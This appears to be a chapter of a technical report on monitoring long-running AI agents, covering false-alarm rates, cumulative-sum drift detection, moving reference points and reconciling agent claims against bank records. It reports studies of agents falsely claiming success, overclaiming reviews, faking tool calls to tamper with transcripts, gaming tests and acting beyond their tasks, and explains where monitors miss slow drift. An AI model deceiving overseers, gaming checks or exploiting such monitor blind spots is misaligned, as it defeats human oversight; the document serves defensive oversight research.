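| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 0.0051% |

In the last column, the limit for the 1,000-step invoice run is one false alarm in about 19,500 acceptable steps. The monitor would have to pass almost 60,000 acceptable steps without a false alarm before the owner could be 95% confident that it met this limit.

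Tests on short runs can hide this problem. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, the judge without history flagged 38.2% of safe runs. If those runs had the average length of 8.3 steps and the errors were independent, the judge wrongly flagged about 5.6% of steps. At that rate, it would flag about 94% of safe 50-step runs.

Better training labels can reduce false alarms considerably. The monitor for web agents was first trained with every step of a failed run labelled as a sign of failure. It then stopped 87–93% of successful runs, because failed runs often begin with the same sensible steps as successful ones. When the failure label was applied only from the decisive error onwards, the monitor still stopped about 28% of successful runs at the same threshold.

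### Errors that come together

A monitor's errors are rarely independent. If one supplier uses an unusual invoice format, a monitor that misreads it once will probably misread it every time. False alarms therefore cluster, and fewer runs have any than if the errors were independent.

In an extreme case, the monitor's verdicts on a clean run might come in blocks of ten identical ones. A run of 200 steps would then contain only 20 independent verdicts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, compared with 87% if all 200 verdicts were independent. The average would still be two false alarms per run, because the runs that had any would average about 11. So when errors cluster, the formula for independent errors overstates how many runs have false alarms, but not the total number of alarms. A reviewer can dismiss a cluster quickly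 if its alarms clearly share a cause.

Correlation does more damage when it affects missed errors. Suppose a monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each of the 40 overpayments between the first delivery charge and the checkpoint at step 500. It would almost certainly catch at least one, since the chance of missing all 40 is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. But every overpayment falls within the monitor's $15 tolerance, so 40 checks detect no more than one would. Cumulative-sum detectors, which add up small deviations over many steps, can catch this kind of error.

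*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into 374 tool calls while keeping each call's format valid. The part of the rule-based monitor that should have reacted fired in 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without an inserted error. The wrong calls ran normally and returned normal results, so the monitor had nothing to detect, and running it again on the same evidence would not help. In the shop, a payment to the wrong supplier would look just as normal if that supplier existed and the bank accepted the payment.

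### Actions that nobody can undo

The best argument for judging each step is that some actions cannot be undone. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming them, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. A review at the end of a test could have documented the agents' actions against these people but not prevented them. It is too early to know how much the monitoring helps.

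In the invoice run, the owner could rebuild a deleted ledger but might never recover a payment to a fraudster's account. Most steps are less dangerous, since three of the five steps for each invoice only read documents, and the owner can correct a ledger entry later. The monitor could therefore hold back only the 200 payments and any unusual command, such as a deletion. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this cuts the expected number of false alarms on a clean run from ten to two, though by the formula above 87% of clean runs would still have at least one.

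A monitor that judges only the irreversible steps still needs information from the other steps when it makes each decision. Whether an email leaks data depends on what the agent read before writing it, and whether a payment is right depends on the purchase order and the delivery note.

The monitor should pause an action on weaker suspicion when more is at stake. A pause is worthwhile when the probability of an error multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the cost of the pause. If a pause takes $5 of the owner's time and a wrong payment would lose $500, the monitor should pause any payment with more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

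This rule fails for the delivery charges when the monitor applies it to one step at a time. An extra $10 justifies a $5 pause only if it is more likely than not to be an error, and most small differences between invoices and orders are legitimate. The monitor therefore allows the first overpayment and, for the same reason, each later one. But the agent repeats the mistake on every later invoice, so pausing at the first overpayment would have saved the shop up to $1,400.

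## Adding up weak signals over many steps

A continuous monitor with memory could add up small differences, such as the $10 delivery charges, and raise an alarm as soon as the sum becomes suspicious. If the monitor does this well enough, it could catch slow drift without any checkpoints.

Statisticians call this change detection. The monitor calculates a statistic from all the scores so far and tests it against a threshold, instead of testing each step's score separately. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that this method suits deployed language models because operators need to know whether the system's behaviour has changed, as well as whether a single answer is good. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) judges such monitors by their average detection delay and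 by the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed.

### A small shift over 400 steps

Suppose the scores in normal work average zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. Then the agent drifts, and the average rises to 0.2. No single step stands out, because a score of 1.2 is unremarkable with or without the drift.

The sum of the scores is more informative. After n steps, the drift has added 0.2n to it. The random variation in the sum grows only with the square root of n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The sum is therefore 0.2n/√n = 0.2√n standard deviations above the average for a clean run, which is 2 after 100 steps and 4 after 400. About one clean run in 44 would exceed 2 standard deviations, and about one in 32,000 would exceed 4.

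This calculation assumes independent scores. If they came in blocks of ten identical values, the sum would be just 1.3 standard deviations from normal after 400 steps.

### Page's cumulative-sum rule

A monitor rarely knows when drift began, so it cannot know where to start the sum. The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM. The sum S starts at zero, and after each step t with score x_t the monitor calculates

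S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

The method raises an alarm when the running sum S_t exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and designers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. With k = 0.1, the sum tends to fall by 0.1 per step in normal work and rise by 0.1 per step during the drift. The sum can't go below zero, so a long period of good work does not offset later drift.

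*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the rule to detect when a model's written reasoning becomes confident. It gives an equivalent definition of S_t as the largest sum of x − k that the monitor could get by starting at any earlier step. The rule therefore covers every possible starting point while storing only one number.

In the shop, x is the amount paid minus the agreed price. Suppose the allowance k is $5 and the threshold h is $20. Subtracting the allowance cancels most honest differences of a few dollars. Each delivery charge adds $10 − $5 = $5 to S, so if S was at zero before the first charge, it passes $20 at the fifth, on step 324. By then the shop has lost $50, compared with $400 by the checkpoint after step 500. However, the monitor has to fetch the purchase orders itself, because the agent has stopped opening them.

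*Many Steps into One* (2026) credits Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986), among others, with proving that the rule is optimal. If the designer knows how the scores behave before and after the change, no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay. Designers of agent monitors seldom know this. With k = 0.1 and h = 23, the rule detects a shift of 0.2 after about 190 steps on average, but takes about 1,600 to detect a shift of 0.05, which is smaller than the allowance k.

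### Memory or a review point?

A checkpoint at step 400 could test the total once instead of updating a sum after every step. The table compares these two methods and a monitor that judges each step alone, using the same kind of data. Each has a threshold that gives a false alarm in about 5% of clean 400-step runs. The figures come from standard approximations for independent, normally distributed scores.

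| Monitor | Raises an alarm when | Detects drift that lasts all 400 steps | Detects drift that starts at step 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | One score exceeds 3.66 | 10% | 5% |
| Cumulative sum with k = 0.1 | S exceeds 23 | 95% | about 70% |
| One test at step 400 | The total exceeds 33 | 99% | 64% |

Most of the improvement comes from memory, which raises detection of the longer drift from 10% to 95% without any checkpoint. The single test detects slightly more, because it can raise a false alarm only once and so can use a lower threshold relative to the drift. But it never raises an alarm before step 400, while the cumulative sum raises one near step 190 on average.

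When the drift starts halfway through, the single test loses its advantage. The total includes 200 steps of pure noise, so it is only 2 standard deviations from normal instead of 4. The cumulative sum stays close to zero during the first half and can then respond to the drift.

At each checkpoint, the reviewer should consider evidence from earlier steps as well as the latest ones. If four checkpoints each tested only the latest 100 steps, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, they would detect 88% of the longer drifts, compared with 99% for one test of all 400 steps.

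On these numbers, stopping the agent adds little to what a continuous monitor can detect from the same scores. A checkpoint is justified only if it uses better evidence, such as records that are too slow or expensive to fetch at every step.

### Fixed and moving reference points

A monitor also needs a reference for what counts as normal. Zhou and colleagues found that as few as 30 examples of normal data kept false alarms under control in their tests on text and images. The designer must then decide whether to keep this reference fixed or update it as the agent's behaviour changes.

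Checkpoints can miss a large error that builds up in small steps if the reviewer compares each value with the last accepted one. Suppose a reviewer accepts any price within 2% of the last accepted price, and the agent pays 2% more each time. After 20 reviews, the price has risen about 49%, so a $500 order costs $743. A reviewer who always compared the price with the original $500 would object at the second review, when the difference reached 4%. Auditors face the same problem when uncorrected errors stay in the data they use to judge later transactions.

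Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated agents that gradually used riskier tools or delegated work through more layers of other agents. One monitor checked each action against a list of forbidden tools and a limit on delegation. A second monitor compared recent behaviour with a fixed record of the first 50 steps. In three 1,000-step runs, the first monitor flagged nothing, while the deviation measured by the second grew.

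The simulation was bound to record zero violations, because its agents had no forbidden tools to choose from and delegated at most five layers deep when the limit was ten. It illustrates that an agent can drift far without breaking a rule, but not how often this happens. Detecting the drift with the frozen reference also took hundreds of steps. In the 1,000-step runs, the drift began at step 50, but the deviation score didn't pass the threshold of 0.20 until steps 336, 794 and 802.

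Fernandez also tested a detector with a moving reference in 300-step versions of the runs. When the mix of tools changed, its score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 by the end, because the drifted steps had become part of its reference. The detector still scored higher than the frozen monitor in two of the three runs, though the two scores measure different things.

A fixed reference has the opposite weakness, because it can raise false alarms when agents change as they should. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another, while the correct answers to some questions changed over time. A monitor with a fixed reference kept raising alarms because the agents were learning, while one that used the latest 200 rounds as its reference avoided these false alarms.

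The researchers then gradually corrupted one agent until it answered 75% of questions with a planted phrase. The moving monitor clearly detected the change when it took 10 rounds. When it took 800, the group's behaviour mostly stayed within the moving limits, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

### What a self-adjusting threshold can miss

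*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates the exact loss from a moving reference for one common monitor design. The monitor adjusts its threshold to flag a set share of steps, here 10%. It raises the threshold by 0.045 standard deviations after each alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after each step without one. These changes cancel out when the monitor flags one step in ten.

If the scores suddenly jump by 3 standard deviations, the monitor raises 60 extra alarms in total and then goes back to flagging 10% of steps, even though the fault is still there. A slow drift produces an even weaker signal. If the scores rise by 0.001 per step, the threshold has to rise at the same speed. With p as the share of flagged steps, this means

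0.045p − 0.005(1 − p) = 0.001,

so p = 12%. After 10,000 steps, the scores are 10 standard deviations above normal, and the monitor still flags only 12% of steps.

Someone tracking the share of flagged steps could notice the extra two percentage points. In simulations, a second detector that checked this share over 800 steps found drifts that added as little as 1.2 points in all 40 runs, but only when Atarmla set its threshold to allow for the monitor's self-correction. With a threshold from the usual formula for independent alarms, the detector found none of them.

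No monitor that must tolerate legitimate drift up to a certain speed in either direction can reliably detect a fault that drifts at up to twice that speed. Suppose the shop's owner accepts that prices may rise or fall by $1 per invoice. If prices are falling by $1 per invoice while the agent's overpayment grows by $2 per invoice, the amounts paid rise by $1 per invoice, exactly as they would if prices were rising by $1 and the agent were paying correctly.

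This is a worst case, because it requires legitimate drift that hides the fault. It also assumes that the monitor has only the amounts paid. With the suppliers' current price lists, it could separate the legitimate drift from the fault. A sensible design would therefore tie the price reference to the purchase orders, and let a reference move only for things that may legitimately change, such as the number of steps per invoice.

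### Results on agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested cumulative sums on 2,823 agent runs. The monitor learned from healthy runs to predict features of the agent's next step, such as its text and its choice of tool, and added up the prediction errors with Page's rule. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that scored separately how unusual each step was.

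Memory helped more the longer a run continued after the fault began, so short tests underestimate how well monitors that accumulate evidence perform. Across 1,002 runs with planted faults, the detection rate of the monitor with memory was 9 percentage points higher than that of the monitor without memory when at most three steps followed the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

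The monitor detected 66–86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five sets of runs that contained them. But every monitor that relied on how surprising each step was missed slow goal drift. This is probably because these monitors predict each step from the agent's own recent steps, so their predictions shift along with the drift and each step adds almost nothing to the cumulative sum.

The monitor's baseline for normal behavior also depended heavily on the agent. When Dubey calibrated it on one small model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, the monitor ranked failing runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama largely fixed this. On a collection of runs from another project, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures at a false-alarm target of 5%. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault,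 which left little time to accumulate evidence.

Where a simpler check was available, it did better than the statistical monitor. In one set of runs, a program recalculated the agent's stated totals from the results its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 healthy runs. The recalculation is exact, so it doesn't need many steps to separate a small error from noise, as a cumulative sum does.

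*Beyond Suspicious Steps* compares each run with the user's request instead of with normal behaviour. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires. At each step, the model records whether the agent stays within its role, pursues the requested goal and has evidence for what it does. Fixed formulas turn these records into a deviation score u_t and add it to a fading sum, s_t = γs_(t−1) + u_t, where γ sets how much of the previous sum is kept.

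The researchers tested this on 248 runs from desktop, financial and clinical tasks. With the two larger of three monitoring models, it scored above 93% in every domain on F1, a measure that combines the share of drifting runs detected with the share of alarms that are correct. It left at least 95.8% of the sound runs unflagged. But the runs averaged only 7.9 steps, and a single high-scoring step could also raise an alarm, so the main results don't show how much adding up weak signals contributed.

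Comparing the agent's work with the request seems to have mattered more than reading more of its history. In a harder set of runs, the agent looked busy but left part of the task undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. Judges that read one step, three steps or the whole record without a structured description of the task scored near zero on these runs. Even the new monitor had a median F1 of only 18.2%. It did well on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether the work is complete, reaching 98.4% with GPT-4o. In the financial and clinical tasks, which mostly involve reading, it often had no visible sign of completion to check.

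### Results on long dialogues

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) studied 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracked something like a budget or a warehouse's stock, and every turn had an exact answer. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy.

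The detectors missed this decline because it began at the first turn, leaving no healthy period for comparison. Some measures even seemed to improve. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between repeated samples of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can keep reasoning consistently from a wrong balance.

Şenol then replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, which prevented the collapse. The only change left to detect was a scheduled increase in question difficulty. A cumulative-sum detector with rules fixed in advance caught this increase within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

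Part of the problem was the detector's design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but some of the changes came at turn 34. A later version compared each turn with a fixed reference from turns 1 to 30 and caught 13 to 15 of 18, depending on the model. It also raised false alarms, including in 3 of 12 stable dialogues with Llama-3 70B. Both versions used data on whether each answer was correct, which a monitor of a working agent usually lacks. When the later version used the coherence of the model's reasoning instead, it caught only 5 to 8 of 18.

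A single run may contain too little information to reveal a fault. Şenol calculated that if a model normally gets 80% of answers right, one check of a 20-turn average can reliably detect only drops of at least about 24 percentage points. Pooling the same turns from 18 dialogues reduces this to about 5 points. In simulations, the actual detectors, which check repeatedly, needed a drop of about 50 points in a single dialogue, while the real drops were 10 to 30 points. Pooling can reveal a fault that many runs share, such as a bad model update. It is much less useful for the shop's owner, whose delivery-charge error occurs in only one run.

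### Memory that fades by the clock

Some monitors give errors less weight as they age. This works badly if age is measured in seconds instead of steps, because the time between an agent's steps varies so much. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, demonstrated this on 20 recorded coding runs by changing only the simulated time between actions.

One of the monitors added 0.15 to a sum for each error and raised an alarm at 0.7. The sum lost half its value every 150 seconds. With one second between steps, the sum barely decays from one step to the next. Five errors in quick succession set off the alarm, and a sum at its maximum of 1 takes 77 error-free steps, or 77 seconds, to fall below the threshold. With 60 seconds between steps, the sum loses about 24% before each new step. Even if every step produced an error, the sum would level off at about 0.62 (0.15/0.24), which is too low to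 set off the alarm.

Modgil's main monitor, which used a more elaborate score with the same half-life, showed the same two extremes. With gaps of up to one second, it sounded its alarm almost constantly in all 20 runs. With gaps of 60 seconds, it reached its threshold in only one run, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more, it never did. A cumulative sum that subtracted a fixed allowance per step gave identical alarms at every gap length.

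But counting by steps doesn't make the alarms correct. The cumulative sum allowed for errors in 10% of steps, while the actual error rates ranged from 9% to 64%. It fired 26 times in a typical run. To reduce repeated alarms from the main monitor, Modgil had it fire only when the score rose past the threshold, and not again until the score had fallen well below it. This version fired at most three times per run at every speed.

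In Modgil's timed runs with a small model, the median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds, which would put the main monitor in its permanent-alarm range. According to a correction to the paper, a production system with stronger models acted more slowly, and its sessions were shorter, so the monitor received too little evidence to reach its maximum. A long-running agent can reach both extremes in one run. For the stock-ordering agent that works in short bursts and then waits two days for a manager's approval, the alarm would stay on during a burst of errors, but the monitor would retain no evidence of those errors by the time the approval arrived.

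## Reconciling the agent's claims with independent records

At a reconciliation checkpoint, the reviewer checks directly whether the agent did what it reported, whereas a monitor that adds up weak signals has to infer from the agent's behaviour that something has gone wrong.

### Reconciling the first 100 invoices

Suppose the owner pauses a new run of the invoice task after step 500, when the agent has handled 100 of the 200 invoices. The agent reports that it has paid all 100, and its ledger lists 100 payments totalling $50,000.

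Freezing the run makes the ledger and the bank's records cover the same period. If the agent kept paying invoices during the review, each new payment would look like a discrepancy. The reviewer then restates the goal and constraints from the owner's original request: pay the price in the purchase order, pay only if the goods have arrived, and keep the ledger up to date. The agent's own summary of the task is not reliable enough for this, because compaction may have removed a condition.

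Next, the reviewer lists the agent's claims specifically enough to check them against a record. "All invoices processed" is too vague, but "Paid $480 for invoice 91" can be checked against one line on a bank statement. The reviewer downloads the statement from the bank, because a copy supplied by the agent would be another claim to check.

The statement lists 98 payments totalling $48,990, which is $1,010 less than the ledger. The reviewer checks each payment against the ledger, the purchase orders and the delivery notes, and finds four differences.

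| Invoice | Agent's ledger | Independent records | Kind of difference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Paid $450 | Order for $450, bank payment of $540 | Error | Recover $90 and correct the ledger |
| 88 | Paid $700 | Bank payment of $700, no delivery note | Unauthorised action | Escalate to the owner |
| 91 | Paid $480 | Bank rejected the payment | Missing work | Pay the invoice |
| 100 | Paid $620 | Payment still pending at the bank | Timing | Look again at the next checkpoint |

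Invoices 72, 91 and 100 explain the whole gap, since $480 + $620 − $90 = $1,010. Invoice 88 adds nothing to it, because the ledger and the bank records both show that the agent paid $700. The reviewer finds this payment only because the delivery note is missing, which is why accountants match orders, receipts and payments. To catch small repeated overpayments like the $10 delivery charges, the reviewer also compares total payments with total orders.

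The reviewer sorts the differences because each kind needs a different response. The pending payment needs no repair, but it has to appear on the next statement. If it doesn't, the reviewer reclassifies it as missing work. The records show what invoices 72 and 91 should have cost, so a program could make those repairs. Invoice 88 needs a decision from the owner, who may prefer to wait for the goods or to ask for the money back. That payment is also a reason to check, before the agent continues, whether the rule about deliveries is still in its context.

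### When the confirmation gets lost

Invoice 91 was easy to classify because the bank recorded a rejection. Suppose instead that the agent sends a payment and receives only a timeout. Either the bank paid and its confirmation got lost, or the bank never paid. The agent should try again only if the bank never paid, because otherwise it would pay the supplier twice.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, O(h) what the agent observes after h, and A(h) the set of actions that are safe after h. The agent faces operational ambiguity when

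O(h) = O(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The observations are identical in both cases and no action is safe in both, so a more capable model may guess better but can't guarantee the right choice.

The agent or the reviewer can look up the payment at the bank to tell the two cases apart. Alternatively, the bank can attach a reference to each payment and process each reference only once, which makes a second attempt safe in both cases. Wang tested protections of this second kind by dropping the confirmation after an action had taken effect. Across 72 matched pairs of runs with three models, the protections reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points, which would leave a reviewer fewer duplicates to find and reverse.

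### How often the final report is wrong

False success is an agent's report that a task is complete when the system's state shows it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured it in two sets of test runs. One set had 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents from eight model families were asked to change flights, arrange returns and repair phone connections. A program compared the final state with the one the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (36%) they told the customer the work was done. If every successful agent also reported success, about 7% of all success reports were false.

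The other set comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated email, payment and music apps. When an agent finishes, it enters "success" or "fail" in a status field. Of 1,879 failed runs with an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success". This is a share of failed runs, not of all success reports, and it excludes two agent designs that entered "success" whenever they finished. The models were of GPT-4o's generation. In the customer-service runs, which used newer models, agents presented between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length, and in its reasoning it tended to argue that the action must have worked, without checking.

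Results from the customer-service tasks also hint that independent checks help. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the phone's state. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain with such a check and also differed from the others in many other ways.

Agents also misreport how much work they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, for instance to look for security flaws in a billing service or errors in mathematical proofs. Every set fit in the model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent's tool results included a single line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

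In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. So the agent gave the user a misleading report in about 55% of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

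Reading a file doesn't change it, so checking the state could not have shown that these claims were false. Smyth and colleagues relied on the log of tool calls instead. A reviewer therefore needs records of the agent's actions as well as their results.

### Progress reports in the middle of a task

Most checkpoints come before the work is finished, when an agent's account of its progress can be much less accurate than at the end. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents in the same customer-service tests end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

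GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label more than 90% of the time before they acted and 87–89% of the time after they finished, but only 6–12% of the time in between. In contrast, after the researchers removed extra formatting around its labels, GPT-6 Astra was right in all 726 cases in the middle of a task but in only 48% of cases after completion.

Most of these errors understated progress. When GPT-6 Astra was wrong about a completed task, it always named an earlier stage. Some of the mid-task errors may come from the labels themselves. An agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another could reasonably call itself "ready to act", although the instructions reserved that label for when nothing had changed yet. The runs in which every mid-task label was wrong were concentrated in tasks with several faults.

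The reviewer should also check the items that the agent lists as unfinished, because the agent may repeat work that is already done. For example, if it lists an invoice as unpaid when the bank has already paid it, it may pay the invoice again.

Handing work over can make an agent overstate its progress. In a separate test with scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. The same work remained unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. In the shop, an agent that had only queued a payment for the owner's approval might report the invoice as paid.

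### Judges that trust confident language

Advani tested whether language models could detect false success in the customer-service runs by reading only the transcripts, without fetching any records. The test used five judge models and five prompts, scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification did not improve its score.

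The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence. Regardless of the actual outcome, they rated runs described with words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs where the agent openly admitted failure, by an average of 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score came from a judge that did not receive the agent's closing message.

Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this result is weak evidence against them. The judges had to say whether each task was complete, but the score measured how well their answers separated false successes from failures the agent had admitted. The tasks in both groups were incomplete, so a perfect judge would have rejected them all and scored about 0.5.

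The transcripts did contain signs of false success. A simple classifier, trained on word frequencies in runs with known outcomes, caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. The best judge caught 13%. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were sound, and it lost much of its accuracy when trained on airline tasks and used on retail ones, or the reverse. Its best use is to choose which runs to check against the state first.

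### What checking the state achieves

In another experiment, Wang made tools return false results, such as a success message when the requested change had not happened. He let some agents, but not others, check the actual state before reporting. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 38 points.

The benefit varied by model, from 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported cautiously enough to avoid these claims without the check. The check helped more, by 52 points across 27 pairs, when a tool had done only part of the work but reported finishing all of it. Every run contained a planted fault, so the experiment measures how well a check works when something goes wrong, not how often that happens.

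*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds state checks into an agent that operates desktop programs. Each requirement starts as pending. Only a verifier can mark it as verified, or as invalidated if later evidence conflicts with it. In one run, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document. The verifier found no image file and kept the requirement pending until a command confirmed that the image was on the disk.

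The researchers tested this verifier on the final claims of completion in 354 runs. It accepted 81% of the completed tasks when given evidence such as files, command outputs and web addresses, and 67% when given only screenshots. But the better evidence hardly helped it reject false claims. The published scores imply that about 72% of the tasks it accepted were complete, compared with about 73% with screenshots alone. Better evidence mainly reduced wrong rejections of finished work, which send the agent back to redo something.

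The whole agent's success is harder to attribute to these checks. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, StructAgent completed 62.2% of tasks, compared with 31.6% for the model alone. But Agent S3, an older system that doesn't make progress depend on a verifier in this way, completed 60.2% with the same model.

Checking a claim also does not finish the work. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a set number of items, such as 20 small corrections to data files, and used a program to check each item. Under their "verifier-gated completion", the software counts the distinct items that have passed and does not let the agent stop until the count reaches the target, so a false claim of completion cannot end the task early.

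On the correction tasks, agents under this rule completed none of 144 runs, and agents without it also completed none. The rule blocked their claims, but they kept inspecting the same items or submitted nothing until their budget ran out. When the software also kept a list of pending, attempted and passed items and directed the agent to the next one, agents completed 25–50% of runs, depending on the model. On easier tasks, in which agents only had to find files and code that met a description, they succeeded in 3–47% of runs with the stopping rule alone and 69–78% with the list as well.

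The shop's reviewer should therefore reject the claim that all invoices are paid and use the bank statement to list the unpaid ones, so that the agent knows which invoices to act on.

### Records that the agent can write

Some data that looks like a record of the state is the agent's own claim. AppWorld's status field, for example, is stored in a database, outside the agent's text, but the agent fills it in. A reviewer who checked that field would have found "success" for all 1,425 false successes. A program had to check the apps themselves to expose them.

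The log of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own claims, provided the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite a case in which this condition failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

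The reviewer has to establish who wrote each record, who can change it, and how it reached the reviewer. Staff sign the shop's delivery notes, but if the agent scans and files them, it could file one under the wrong invoice. The experiment with physics solutions suggested that a tainted record may be worse than a missing one.

### Misconduct that leaves a correct result

An agent can break the rules and still end up with the correct result. Suppose it pays invoice 88 before the goods arrive. The goods arrive at step 520, and the next review comes at step 750. By then the purchase order, delivery note and bank statement agree, so the reviewer can detect the early payment only by comparing the payment and delivery dates.

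*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated environment that an AI agent had built to train another model. The model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery accurately. In two runs, it tried a route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the delivery. In one run, the model apologised and explained the problem, while in the other it claimed that it had delivered the clips. In both runs, it later obtained permission, completed the delivery and earned full reward.

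The program that set the reward checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state, but not the conversation history. The false statement therefore did not lower the model's reward, and training on such rewards does nothing to encourage honest reporting.

Huang and colleagues describe a better check for another environment, in which a model had to archive certain files before deleting them. An early version passed runs that created an extra, forbidden archive. The revised version compares the complete set of files with the expected one and checks the history of actions, so it rejects both the extra archive and any deletion made before the archiving.

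Agents may often reach correct results through faulty procedures. Advani cites an analysis by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks and invented messages, in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes.

### Verified work that later steps undo

A reconciliation is valid only for the moment when the reviewer froze the run. After the review at step 500, the agent might process a credit note and overwrite the already approved ledger entry for invoice 30. A reviewer who looked only at new entries at the next checkpoint would miss the change.

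Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs of their agent and found that the verifier was mainly responsible for 30% of the failures. The most common type of failure was a wrong judgement about the state, in which the system accepted weak evidence, overlooked a completed requirement, or did not detect that a later action had undone earlier work.

Changes to approved entries are easy to detect when the records are digital. At each checkpoint, the reviewer stores a copy of the approved entries where the agent can't reach it. At the next checkpoint, a program compares the records with that copy and lists every approved entry that has changed. The reviewer then has to explain only the changed entries and the new ones.

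### Goals without a record

Some goals have no independent record to compare the agent's claims with. In the desktop tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the verifier still relied heavily on screenshots for text documents and presentations, where success often depends on the layout. Cai and colleagues' method needs a program that can check each item during the run, so it doesn't apply when only a person can judge the result, and only at the end.

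Even a good record may not cover everything the owner cares about. A signed delivery note proves that boxes arrived, but the contents may be broken. If the owner asked the agent to be polite to suppliers, a bank statement won't show whether it was. The reviewer should list the instructions that no record could confirm, so that the owner doesn't mistake a clean reconciliation for proof that the agent followed all of them.

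### Better evidence or regular timing?

The gains in these experiments came from state checks triggered by specific events rather than run at regular intervals. Wang's agents checked the result of an action before reporting on it, StructAgent's verifier checked after each subgoal, and Cai and colleagues' program checked each item on submission. None of the experiments compared the same check at different intervals. Their results therefore support checking the state but don't show whether periodic checks help.

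In the shop, a program with access to the right records could act on three of the four differences sooner than the checkpoint. It could block the payments for invoices 72 and 88 before the money left the account, and report the rejection of invoice 91 as soon as the bank recorded it. It would do worse than the checkpoint on the fourth. If the bank posts payments overnight, a program that looked for each payment on the statement immediately would raise 200 false alarms in a run of 200 invoices, so a check has to wait until the record it relies on exists.

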